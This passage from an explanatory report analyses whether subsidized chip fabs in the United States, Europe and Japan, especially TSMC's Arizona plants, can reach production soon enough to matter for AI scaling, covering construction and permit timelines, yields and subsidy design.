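# Will subsidized chip factories in the United States, Europe and Japan arrive in time to affect AI scaling?

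## The question and what is needed to follow it

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon. Since the early 2020s, governments in the United States, Europe and Japan have subsidized domestic fabs because most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, including nearly all of those that train and run leading AI systems. Over the same period, AI companies have relied on scaling, which means training larger models with more computation and running them on more chips. Whether the new fabs can affect that growth depends on how the schedule for building them compares with the schedule for AI scaling.

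Construction sets the slower timeline. A fab often costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, as the British magazine Prospect notes. On 4 December 2026 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates contract chipmaking, broke ground on its fifth fab in Phoenix, Arizona. The announcement gave no production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The size of TSMC's Arizona investment doesn't show when the fab will ship chips either, and the figure is disputed. President Trump put it at $365 billion, and the company replied that it was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

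Demand for AI computing power, or compute, changes from quarter to quarter. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the compute of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the compute sold per quarter would grow more than fifteenfold in three years, which is a short time for a chip factory project.

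### From a design to a data center

An AI chip starts as a design. Companies such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD decide what the circuit should do, model its logic in software and turn the model into a physical layout. This takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge chip, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Designers follow a kit of rules that the fab supplies for one particular manufacturing process, so a finished design is specific to that process. A new fab that runs a different process cannot simply take over the order. Even if the new fab runs the same process, customers have to check that its production line makes their design correctly.

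Fabrication turns the layout into a physical chip. It starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon usually 300 millimetres across. The fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, exposes the chemical to ultraviolet light in the pattern of a photomask (a kind of stencil), washes away part of the coating and etches the material underneath. Other steps implant substances that change how the silicon conducts electricity. Repeating these steps builds the transistors, and further layers of metal connect them. The process takes hundreds of steps, and a single speck of dust can ruin a chip, so the fab needs very clean air.

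Printing the finest patterns on a chip requires an EUV tool, a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that tracks AI's growth, lists EUV tools among the main chokepoints in the supply chain.

Each generation of chip manufacturing technology is called a process node. TSMC's recent nodes include N5, N4, N3 and N2, with A16 and A14 to follow, and Intel has one called 18A. The numbers once referred to a length on the chip but are now only labels, so the name A14 doesn't mean the chip has 1.4-nanometre features. Nodes differ in how densely the fab can pack transistors, how much power the transistors draw and sometimes how they work. The US standards agency NIST describes N2 as a move to a new transistor structure, the nanosheet, with gains in density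 and energy efficiency. A16 keeps that structure and delivers power from the back of the wafer.

"Leading edge" means the newest processes in volume use, which in 2026 are the 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre classes. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC's first. The report still describes TSMC as dominant and leading-edge capacity as in short supply.

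AI processors do not always use the newest node. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* dataset, which covers 2024 and 2025, counts 3-nanometre-class and 5-nanometre-class wafers as the ones used in AI chips. N4, the process at TSMC's first Arizona fab, belongs to the 5-nanometre family. So a fab one step behind the leading edge can still matter a good deal for AI, at least for a while.

The usual measure of a fab's size is wafers per month, counted as wafers started. It is a convenient number and a slightly treacherous one, because it leaves out what the fab prints on the wafers and how much of it works. The share of chips on a wafer that work is the yield. In the simplest textbook model, defects land on the wafer at random, and

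yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. Suppose D is 0.1 (an illustrative value, not any company's figure). A phone-sized chip of 100 square millimetres then has a yield of about 90%. An AI processor of 800 square millimetres has a yield of about 45%, on the same wafer, in the same fab. Designers recover some of the loss by switching off the damaged parts of large chips and selling the rest.

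TSMC's Arizona chief said in October 2024 that early yields there were about four percentage points above those of comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, find this encouraging but have two reservations. The first is that the process had already been running in Taiwan for more than two years, so TSMC had worked out its problems before moving it. The second is that most of the early Arizona output was AMD and Apple chips of around 100 square millimetres, while the Taiwanese fabs were making Nvidia processors of nearly 800. The City of Phoenix's later *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona* describes the yields as comparable to Taiwan's, a more modest and probably more useful claim.

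After a processor leaves the fab, it still needs memory placed close beside it to become an AI chip. Ordinary memory is too slow, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips linked by vertical connections through the silicon. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. According to Epoch AI, HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit. TSMC's main version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on a layer of silicon that carries signals between them. Nvidia's H100 package holds one large processor and six memory stacks. Packaging usually happens in a different building from fabrication, and sometimes on a different continent, so a country can have a leading-edge fab and still need to send its wafers abroad for packaging before anyone can use the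 chips.

The chip then goes onto a circuit board, the board into a server and the server into a rack in a data center, where it needs electricity and cooling. Chips differ so much in computing power that analysts often count in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100.

Once the factories exist, producing a chip does not take very long. In its component estimates, Epoch AI assumes a lag of 12 weeks between counting the logic wafers and selling the finished chip, and 8 weeks for packaging and memory. For new plants, the delay that matters most is the time needed to build the factory and ramp up production.

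### Where leading-edge production sits

Patel and colleagues say Taiwan has over 90% of the world's advanced-node capacity. They do not define "advanced", and Taiwan's share depends heavily on the definition. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* reports older estimates from the market research firm TrendForce, which gave Taiwan 68% of capacity for all processes at 16/14 nanometres and below, and 80% for processes that use EUV. Taiwan's share rises as the definition narrows, so a figure above 90% for the newest nodes is plausible.

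TSMC's share of the contract chipmaking market, which often comes up in the same discussions, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how much leading-edge capacity is in Taiwan, because it covers a single company, including its overseas fabs, and a market that includes cheap chips made with old processes.

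Taiwan's position rests on how close its chip firms are to one another, as well as on TSMC's skill. Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters, hosts at least 189 semiconductor firms, and no two TSMC fabs in Taiwan are more than three hours apart by car. When something breaks, the supplier is usually nearby. A senior TSMC executive calls this a "one-hour" ecosystem. A new fab in Arizona or Europe starts without most of that network.

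### Why governments pay, and in what form

The most obvious motive for the subsidies is fear that an earthquake, a blockade or a war could cut off Taiwan's output, which no other country could replace quickly. The director of the US National Economic Council estimated that the 2021 chip shortage, which mostly involved older types of chip, cost the United States about 1% of GDP, or $240 billion. Patel and colleagues use this figure to argue that losing advanced chips altogether would be far worse. Their estimate that restoring the capability from nothing would take decades is a judgment, but their general point is hard to dispute. Joanne Chiao, an analyst at TrendForce, similarly said in the Taipei Times (2023) that governments offer subsidies and tax incentives to reduce their dependence on Taiwan and on Asia generally.

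American officials also had AI in mind. When the US government proposed its support for TSMC's Arizona project, the head of the national standards agency linked it to the country's competitive edge in artificial intelligence, in remarks published by GPEC, the economic development council for greater Phoenix. But a plant can provide insurance against a cut-off while adding little to the total supply of AI chips.

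Chipmakers need persuading to build abroad because they expect to earn less there. TSMC learned this at WaferTech, a fab it founded in Washington State in 1996. The operation took four years to stabilize, and profit margins stayed 20–25% below those on identical products from Taiwan. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, later predicted that the American subsidy effort would prove "a very expensive exercise in futility". TSMC's Arizona fab has since reached volume production, which counts against the strongest reading of that remark. It doesn't answer Chang's narrower complaint that American chips would cost more to make, and that higher cost is why governments need to pay subsidies.

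Public support for fabs comes in five main forms.

- A grant is money that the company does not repay, and governments often release it in stages as the project meets agreed milestones.
- A tax credit reduces the company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on buildings and machines, so the support grows with the project.
- An equity stake gives the government shares in the company in exchange for its money, along with part of any later gain or loss.
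- A loan, or a state guarantee for a bank's loan, provides cheaper capital that the company must pay back.
- Tariff relief spares a company some or all of the import duty on its chips if it promises to invest in domestic plants.

These forms affect the schedule differently. A grant tied to production milestones rewards a company for producing chips. A tax credit that requires construction to begin by a certain date can lead a company to break ground sooner without producing its first wafer any sooner. Tariff relief in return for a pledge may reward a company just for making the announcement.

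Onshore capacity means any chipmaking capacity in the United States, Europe or Japan, whoever owns it. TSMC's Arizona fabs count, although the company is Taiwanese.

### Opening, supplying and arriving in time

Public discussion of these plants tends to run three questions together.

A plant's opening date can refer to the groundbreaking, the completion of the building, tool move-in (when production machines begin to arrive) or volume production (the start of regular output for customers). Volume production is the most useful milestone because it is the first at which customers receive chips. It can come years after the building is finished. The structure of TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete in 2025, but the company's target for volume production is the second half of 2027. Targets also change, and an earlier schedule from NIST had that fab starting in 2028.

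A plant starts to add meaningfully to the supply of AI chips later than it reaches volume production, and some plants may never do so. A fab needs time to ramp, which means climbing from first output to full capacity, and it needs customers who want AI processors. GeekRadar reports that, according to Apple, TSMC's Arizona fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, and wafers used for phones and watches can't be used for data centers. TSMC's first Japanese fab makes older types of chip for image sensors and cars. Even when a fab does make AI processors, someone still has to supply the memory and packaging.

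Whether a plant contributes "meaningfully" also depends on the size of the market. A plant with fixed output supplies a shrinking share of a market that multiplies every year. Its share shrinks more slowly than the growth in AI compute suggests, because part of that growth comes from better chips, and a fab on a current process also benefits from better designs. A subsidized fab "adds" to the world total only if no one would have built that capacity otherwise. If TSMC would have built the same capacity in Taiwan, a fab in Arizona changes where the chips come from but leaves the total roughly the same.

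Does that contribution fall before, during or after the critical years? These are the years just before and after AI first becomes transformative, which means that it changes the economy or the pace of research on the scale of an industrial revolution, though forecasters set the threshold in different places. Construction records cannot establish when those years will be, and the forecasts of AI needed to estimate them differ by decades. Two analysts could therefore agree on every date in TSMC's schedule and still disagree about whether a fab arrives in time.

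## From construction permit to full production: the steps and how long each takes

A leading-edge fab usually needs three to five years from the start of building to full capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 that building a fab takes two to three years and ramping it up takes another one to two (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Wei was answering a question about a possible new competitor, so he had a motive to make the business sound hard, but his estimate fits the other evidence fairly well. He didn't say whether the two to three years include choosing a site and getting permits.

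### Site and permits

A fab needs a large plot with little ground vibration, and supplies of water and electricity that almost never fail. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that a modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day. A leading-edge fab can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, Samsung's plant there shut down for weeks and the company lost over $270 million.

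Design and permitting happen at the same time. Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, estimates that the two take 14–20 months in the United States, 10–18 in Europe and 6–13 in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. In Exyte's estimates, construction starts at the short end of each range, so some of this work evidently continues after construction begins.

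The McKinsey Global Institute says permits add only a few months, because fab construction is modular and permitting can run alongside it. McKinsey and Exyte could both be right, since Exyte counts the whole wait before construction, including design, while McKinsey counts only the extra delay. A company that must finish one application before starting the next will face a wait closer to the one Exyte describes.

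In the United States, approvals come from several levels of government. Air-pollution permits can take 12–18 months for some large projects, according to a 2017 White House report cited by VerWey. Local rules can also cause delays, as they did for the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries when two towns in New York State had to change their zoning for its fab. A private fab needs federal environmental review only if the government's involvement makes it a "major federal action". Such reviews took 4.5 years on average across 1,276 impact statements filed between 2010 and 2018, but that average is a poor forecast for a fab because the statements covered federal projects in general.

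Building on an existing campus seems to be quicker. In January 2026, Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC was applying for a permit for its fourth Arizona fab. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company had begun preparing the site by July. That suggests a wait of months, although TSMC may have started applying well before January, and preparing the ground can require fewer approvals than running a fab.

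### Shell, cleanroom and piping

According to Patel and colleagues, TSMC divides construction into three phases. Builders first put up the "core and shell", which consists of the foundation, steel frame and outer walls. They then install the mechanical and electrical systems, the process piping and the cleanroom. Finally, they connect the production machines.

Other chipmakers often hire one contractor to handle engineering, purchasing and construction. TSMC tenders each job separately and deals with the contractors directly, which saves time and money but presumably works only for an owner that already knows how to build a fab. It used the same method in Arizona, with some contractors who already knew it, as three of the five construction companies involved are Taiwanese. Each Arizona fab has its own building and utility plant but shares the site's backbone infrastructure, so later fabs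 can use work done for the first.

A large fab with a cleanroom of 40,000 square metres takes 30–40 million working hours to build, according to a Semiconductor Digest report on a talk by the Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz. The building accounts for $4–6 billion of a total cost above $20 billion, and machines make up most of the rest. A company can therefore finish a shell fairly cheaply and wait for customers before equipping it, which is one reason a finished building does not guarantee chip production.

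Exyte and McKinsey both put the time from the start of construction to first production at about 24 months in the United States and Europe, including the installation of machines. Neither breaks this down by stage. At TSMC's second Arizona fab, the structure was complete in 2025 and Chen reported tool move-in for the fourth quarter of 2026, which suggests that fitting out the building took roughly a year.

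### Tool move-in and qualification

A company has to order its machines long before the cleanroom is ready. As a rule of thumb, ordinary tools take from six months to more than a year to arrive, and EUV tools take longer. If the company orders early enough, the tools arrive by the time the cleanroom is finished and the wait doesn't lengthen the schedule. TSMC said in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it plans capacity with its tool suppliers well in advance and foresaw no bottlenecks. Three months earlier it had been trying to get deliveries sooner, so there may not be much slack. A newcomer with smaller orders could have a harder time.

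Installation is slow even when everything arrives on time. VerWey notes that a single EUV tool ships in 40 freight containers, spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes. By Exyte's figures, a large fab has about 2,000 tools with an average of 50 connections each, or roughly 100,000 in total.

Engineers then have to make the process work in the new fab. They copy settings from a fab that already runs it, process test wafers and adjust the machines until the results match. This can take up to a year from tool installation, and longer for advanced chips with more than 1,000 manufacturing steps, according to a Nikkei report summarized in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025).

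One reason is that each wafer typically spends three to four months in the fab at the leading edge. A wafer that goes through 1,000 steps in four months averages about eight steps a day, including the waiting between machines. If a fault in an early step shows up only in the finished chip, engineers need another four months to test the correction, which limits them to three such rounds a year. In practice they save time by testing short sections of the process and rushing some wafers through, but they still need some full runs.

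A new fab can reach full production much sooner if its process already works somewhere else. TSMC told investors in April that it prioritizes land in Taiwan for its newest node because the early ramp has to stay close to research and development. An overseas fab therefore tends to receive a process that Taiwan has already debugged, which is easier to transfer but is no longer the newest. If the process doesn't exist yet, the schedule is much longer. TSMC says that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years.

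Customers also test early chips from the new line for performance and reliability. One standard reliability test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Including fabrication and packaging, one round of testing can take around half a year. Much of this overlaps with the fab's own qualification, because the same early wafers can serve both purposes.

Winning customers takes longer than testing the chips. TSMC said in January 2026 that it now engages with customers at least two to three years in advance, according to an earnings call transcript published by SemiWiki. In July Wei repeated a customer's remark that changing chipmakers isn't as easy as buying milk from a different store. So a company that builds a fab before finding customers could wait years for large orders after the fab is working.

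Changing the plan partway through also adds time. According to TrendForce's summary, TSMC was considering a more advanced process for its second Japanese fab, which could require design changes and delay the project.

The second Arizona fab will test the one-year estimate for this stage. In October 2026, TSMC was installing machines there and had brought its target for volume production forward to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of that month's earnings call. That leaves a little under a year to reach volume production with a process that TSMC has run in Taiwan since 2022.

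### First output and ramp

During the ramp, the company keeps adding machines, starts more wafers each month and works to improve yield. TSMC's first Arizona fab began commercial production in the fourth quarter of 2024, and Chen still described it as ramping in July 2026, more than a year and a half later, which is within Wei's range of one to two years.

A fab supplies fewer chips in its first months than its full capacity would imply, because production takes time to ramp up. If output rises in a straight line from zero to full capacity over 18 months, the fab makes half as many wafers in that period as it would at full capacity. It would make the same total if it opened nine months late but ran at full capacity from the start.

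Supplier failures can interrupt a production ramp. Patel and colleagues describe an outage at a gas plant run by Linde, which supplies TSMC's Arizona fab. Impure gas reached the production line, and TSMC had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars. In Taiwan, TSMC uses its own gas systems.

Adding capacity to an existing fab avoids most of these steps. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre chips, which requires no new site or building. Such conversions favour places that already have many advanced fabs, and are one way Taiwan can respond to AI demand sooner than Arizona or Europe can.

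### Two sets of figures that seem to disagree

VerWey's study is the best source on construction times because it has a large sample and a clear method. The sample, drawn from the industry database World Fab Forecast, consists of 635 greenfield fabs (fabs built on new sites) that began construction in 1990 or later and production by December 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days. This doesn't include time spent on permits before construction, and the sample excludes expansions of existing fabs.

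Exyte's figures, which date from 2025, run from permitting and design to the start of wafer production.

| Region | VerWey: construction start to production | Exyte, via Tom's Hardware: before construction + construction |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days (19 months) | no figure |
| South Korea | 620 days (20 months) | no figure |
| Taiwan | 654 days (22 months) | 6 + 13 = 19 months |
| Europe (with the Middle East in VerWey) | 690 days (23 months) | 10 + 24 = 34 months |
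| China | 701 days (23 months) | no figure |
| Americas (United States only in Exyte) | 736 days (24 months) | 14 + 24 = 38 months |
| Southeast Asia (Singapore and Malaysia in Exyte) | 781 days (26 months) | 7 + 16 = 23 months |

In VerWey's data, fabs in the Americas take less than three months longer than fabs in Taiwan, but in Exyte's data an American fab takes twice as long as a Taiwanese one, a difference of 19 months.

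The two sources differ partly because Exyte includes the months before construction. Without those months, Exyte's gap between the United States and Taiwan falls from 19 months to 11. Both sources then give 24 months for the United States, but for Taiwan Exyte gives 13 months and VerWey nearly 22.

An average over three decades hides how much slower construction became in the United States, where the time from the start of construction to production rose from 665 days in 1990–2000 to 918 in 2010–2020. Taiwan's rose from 610 days to 703, then fell to 642. The gap in the most recent decade was therefore 276 days, or about nine months, not far from Exyte's 11. These later averages rest on just 22 American and 27 Taiwanese projects, so a few troubled projects could have moved them.

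VerWey and Exyte also cover different kinds of fabs. VerWey's sample includes both small and large plants, with both old and new processes, and none of its American projects had a capacity of 100,000 wafers per month or more. Exyte describes very large modern fabs. Its Taiwanese figure may also be closer to a best case than an average, since Semiconductor Digest reports that Blaschitz showed one specific fab there that took about 20 months. However, McKinsey's figure of 12–16 months from construction to first production in Taiwan and China supports Exyte's, although McKinsey modelled a 28-nanometre fab.

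Exyte also has a commercial interest here, because it designs and builds fabs and stands to gain when clients worry about delay. It has worked on close to 300 fabs and surely knows how long they take, but its numbers come from a conference talk without a published sample. In the same talk, Blaschitz recommended "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test a digital model of the fab before anyone builds it. The figures are still usable, but they are better treated as an experienced builder's estimate than as a measurement.

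Judging from both sources, a new American fab takes 24 to 30 months from the start of construction to first production, after up to 18 months of permitting and design.

### Why building is slow, and what governments have changed

The data in VerWey's study give only limited support to the explanation in its title, that permits are to blame. The study measures time from the start of construction, so permits obtained earlier can't explain the rise from 665 to 918 days. Permit delays after that point could explain some of it. Fabs also became larger and more complex over those decades, but they did in Taiwan too, where construction times rose much less. Lack of practice is a more promising explanation, because the United States started 55 greenfield fabs in the first decade of the data and 22 in the last.

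Blaschitz also stresses experience. Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half of what Western drawings contain, because the crews build fabs all the time and don't need the detail. If inexperience is the main problem, American construction should speed up as companies build more. Wei told investors in April that TSMC had learned a lot in Arizona and was more confident than a year earlier. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC is shortening the interval between its first two fabs there.

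Another cause is that Taiwanese crews build around the clock, while American and European crews do not, according to Tom's Hardware. Matching Taiwan's pace would take many more workers. If each person works about 170 hours a month, a project of 35 million labor hours needs an average of about 8,600 workers to finish in 24 months and nearly 16,000 to finish in 13. Taiwanese crews probably need fewer hours for the same job, so the real difference would be smaller. McKinsey adds that stricter regulation in Europe and the United States can force companies to adopt designs that take longer to build.

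Suppliers are also further away. Most companies that sell TSMC raw materials had not set up in Arizona by late 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. One Taiwanese maker of specialty gases told VerWey's sources that a factory would cost five to six times as much in the United States as in Taiwan.

Governments have mostly tried to speed up permits. The CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds American fabs, at first risked slowing them down. VerWey had warned in 2021 that a subsidy might turn a private fab into a "major federal action" and so trigger a long environmental review. The United States has since exempted certain fabs from federal environmental assessment, according to Tom's Hardware. The exemption mainly removes a delay that the subsidy would have caused. Fabs still need air-pollution permits and local approvals, so the exemption brings American schedules only a little closer to Taiwan's.

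Air permits have also had some reform. Intel once received a flexible permit for a fab in Oregon that let it make 150–200 changes to equipment and processes without seeking approval for each one, as long as emissions stayed under an agreed limit. VerWey reports that this saved the company hundreds of business days. Such permits are useful for ramping or upgrading an existing fab, but they wouldn't do much for a company still waiting to start construction.

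Taiwan limits how long officials can take to decide on some permits. Patel and colleagues find that permitting takes about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, and they point out that the limits make Taiwanese schedules more predictable as well as shorter. Singapore prepares industrial estates with roads and power in advance, so chipmakers can start building sooner.

Faster permits alone can't close the gap between the United States and Taiwan. By Exyte's figures, an American fab takes 19 months longer than a Taiwanese one, 8 of them before construction and 11 during it. Even with Taiwan's permit times, an American fab would take 30 months to reach its first wafers. Europe is only four months faster than the United States, entirely because of a shorter wait before construction.

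### A fab approved in December 2026

Suppose a company decides in December 2026 to build a leading-edge fab in the United States. It has the money, a site and a process that already works elsewhere. How soon could the fab supply chips?

In the fast case, the company already has its permits and starts building at once. The typical case uses Exyte's 14 months before construction and 24 months of building. The slow case uses 20 months for permits and design, the long end of Exyte's range, and 30 months of building, the American average for 2010–2020. All three cases include four months for the first production wafers to pass through the fab. The ramp then takes 12, 18 or 24 months respectively, in line with Wei's one to two years.

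| Case | Before construction | Construction to first production wafers | First finished wafers | Full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 months | 24 months | April 2029 | April 2030 |
| Typical | 14 months | 24 months | June 2030 | December 2031 |
| Slow | 20 months | 30 months | June 2031 | June 2033 |

These dates are for wafers. Packaging them into finished AI chips takes additional weeks, and longer if packaging plants are full.

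The slow case puts the first finished wafers 54 months after approval. That is less pessimistic than it looks, because TSMC's first Arizona fab, announced in 2020, took about that long to begin commercial production. A later fab on the same campus should be faster, since TSMC now has experience there and the first was built during a pandemic. A company building its first leading-edge fab in a new region might take just as long.

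The fast case could apply to TSMC's fifth Arizona fab, where construction has just begun. If TSMC builds without a pause, the same arithmetic gives first wafers in spring 2029. But TSMC hasn't announced a date, and Wei said in July that the schedule for the wider Arizona expansion would depend on the market and on customers' demand. According to 张, the company had nearly 25 projects under way worldwide by October. These may compete for the same experienced engineers and contractors.

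The same decision would produce chips sooner in Taiwan. Exyte's figure of 19 months, plus four months to process the wafers, would put the first finished wafers in November 2028. TSMC is aiming to be even faster in the southern city of Tainan, where in October 2026 it announced an additional 3-nanometre fab. It plans volume production there in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement, though it may well have begun preparing the site earlier.

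## The United States: which plants will make leading-edge chips, and when

Two new fabs in Arizona already make advanced chips in volume. TSMC's first Phoenix fab runs N4, two nodes behind the company's newest process, N2. An Intel fab in nearby Chandler runs 18A, a 2-nanometre-class process. Most other American projects are at earlier stages, ranging from installing machines in a cleanroom to requesting a local tax break.

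### The law and the money

President Biden signed the CHIPS Act on 9 August 2022. It provided $39 billion for manufacturing subsidies, but the Commerce Department had to set terms, read applications and negotiate with each company. The department finalized TSMC's award of up to $6.6 billion in grants in November 2024, 27 months after the law was signed. It finalized awards of up to $7.86 billion for Intel later that month and up to $4.75 billion for Samsung in December. Companies were paid as their projects met milestones, so most of the money had not yet been paid by the end of 2024.

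The companies had started most of these plants before the CHIPS Act was signed in August 2022. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began building it in 2021. Intel broke ground on two Arizona fabs in September 2021. Samsung chose Taylor, Texas, that November and was preparing the site within months. Intel announced its Ohio project in January 2022 and broke ground a month after the signing. TSMC had also begun its second Arizona fab by December 2022 (TSMC 2022).

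So the grants can't have caused the first wave of building, though the expectation of them may have helped. Patel and colleagues report that Morris Chang has said TSMC went to Arizona at the US government's urging.

Waiting for subsidies probably delayed TSMC's second Arizona fab. In January 2024 Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, told investors that the building's shell was under construction but that TSMC had not decided which manufacturing process to install. He said the choice depended partly on how much the government would offer, and he moved the start of production from 2026 to 2027 or 2028. TSMC was negotiating its subsidy at the time and had an incentive to say this, so the remark is weaker evidence than it seems.

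The CHIPS Act also created an investment tax credit, which companies can claim without negotiating. It was originally worth 25% of what a company spent on a qualifying chip plant and its machines. A July 2025 tax law raised the rate to 35% for property that enters service from 2026 onwards. If all the spending on a $20 billion fab qualified, the credit would be worth $7 billion, more than TSMC's entire grant for three fabs.

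The 2025 law kept the tax credit's original deadline, so construction must begin by 31 December 2026. Under Treasury rules, a company can meet the deadline by starting significant physical work or by spending at least 5% of the cost. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab 27 days before the deadline. TSMC says it is expanding to meet customer demand, but the credit gave it a strong reason to start in December rather than in spring. TSMC receives the credit only when the equipment enters service, so it also has a reason to finish, but the law sets no date for production.

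Trade policy has since become a third form of support. In January 2026 the United States agreed to cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods, and Taiwan promised about $250 billion of new investment in the American technology sector, including TSMC's spending, according to Chan (2026), in *Taiwan's chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion*. Under the deal, a Taiwanese company building an American fab may import chips equal to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying the special duty on semiconductors. The allowance falls to 1.5 times the fab's capacity once it is finished.

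A company planning a fab of 20,000 wafers per month could import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers per month duty-free during construction, and 30,000 afterwards. TSMC probably wouldn't deliberately delay a fab to keep the larger allowance, because a working fab earns far more than the extra allowance is worth, especially when chips are scarce.

NIST attributes TSMC's additional $100 billion pledge of July 2026 to the January deal, while TSMC cites demand from American customers. Both explanations are self-serving but plausible.

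### TSMC's first Arizona fab

The first fab is the only one of these projects to start production in the year originally planned. In 2020 TSMC planned a $12 billion plant that would make 20,000 wafers per month on a 5-nanometre process, with production in 2024. By the time the first machines arrived in December 2022, the company had switched the plan to its N4 process. In July 2023 it postponed production to 2025 because it lacked enough skilled workers to install the equipment. The plant reached volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, ahead of the revised date.

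Volume production began about two years after the first machines arrived, although qualification can normally take one year. The later fabs should go faster because TSMC now has a trained workforce on the site, but their schedules do not allow for another two-year gap.

The fab's yields are good, though Patel and colleagues have reservations because the process is mature and the chips are small. Chip size matters because extra defects reduce the yield of large chips more. In the simple yield model from the opening section, doubling the defect density from 0.1 to 0.2 per square centimetre lowers the yield of a 100-square-millimetre phone chip from 90% to 82%, and that of an 800-square-millimetre AI processor from 45% to 20%. A fab could nearly match Taiwan's yields on phone chips and still be much worse at making large AI processors. Nothing suggests that Arizona has this problem, but a yield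 figure from phone chips can't rule it out.

Supplies have been less reliable. The failure at Linde's gas plant, which forced TSMC to scrap wafers, came in a quarter when the Arizona operation's profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million, according to figures from the journalist Tim Culpan cited by Patel and colleagues. Patel and colleagues valued the scrapped wafers at several million dollars, so the outage probably explains only part of the fall. They are more concerned about the longer term, because TSMC still relies largely on Asian suppliers and engineers. That limits how far it can expand in Arizona until more suppliers move there, and the CHIPS Act doesn't have enough money to bring over the whole supply chain.

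Higher costs no longer seem likely to delay the plants. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points in the next few years, and by three to four points later. Its gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so it can easily afford the reduction while demand lasts.

The fab seems to make mostly phone, tablet and watch chips, along with some processors for data centers. Apple's figure of more than 100 million chips in 2026 gives a rough estimate of its share of the output. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 640 chips of 100 square millimetres, of which perhaps 580 work. If all of Apple's chips were that size, they would need about 14,000 wafers per month, well over half of the 20,000 in the original plan. Watch chips are smaller, so the true number is probably lower.

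This fab also makes AI accelerators, the large processors that train and run AI models. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Phoenix to mark the first American-made wafer of Blackwell, the company's main AI processor at the time. The wafer shows that the fab can make accelerators, but not how many it makes. GeekRadar reports that AMD has also validated its fifth-generation EPYC chips there. These are server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run alongside accelerators. Wei told investors in July that AI agents are increasing demand for CPUs in AI data centers, so EPYC output helps AI somewhat, though it adds little to the computing power that analysts count.

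### The second fab

TSMC announced its second Arizona fab in December 2022 and promised 3-nanometre chips in 2026. The two fabs together would cost roughly $40 billion and make over 600,000 wafers a year, or about 50,000 a month. The date moved to 2027 or 2028 in January 2024, and to 2028 that April, when the government published its preliminary award. In January 2026 Wei brought the date forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). By October the target was the third quarter of 2027. Even if TSMC meets it, the fab will be about a year later than first promised.

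The slip came mostly from TSMC putting up the shell early and waiting to install the machines, rather than from slow construction. An American fab usually takes 24 to 30 months from the start of construction to first production, and this one will have taken nearly five years. The approach was sensible for a company unsure of its subsidy and customers, and it gave TSMC a finished building in 2025, ready for machines when AI demand surged.

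TSMC began installing tools at its second fab in late 2026, according to later reporting. This matches the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), in which Wei said installation at the second fab would begin during 2026. He said only that construction of the third had started. Focus Taiwan reported in January that the 2026 installation date was for the third fab, but the transcript is the better source.

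The target therefore allows less than a year from tool move-in to volume production. If the second fab needed two years, as the first did, volume production would come in late 2028. That delay is plausible but pessimistic, because TSMC now has experienced crews in Phoenix and has made N3 chips in Taiwan since 2022.

TSMC's 3-nanometre fab in Arizona looks the most useful for AI of the plants with a firm date before 2028. Nvidia's Rubin processors, the generation after Blackwell, use a 3-nanometre process. TSMC has said it is adding 3-nanometre fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan to meet demand over several years. But it hasn't published a customer list for the Arizona fab, and phone chips and server CPUs also use 3-nanometre processes.

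### The third fab

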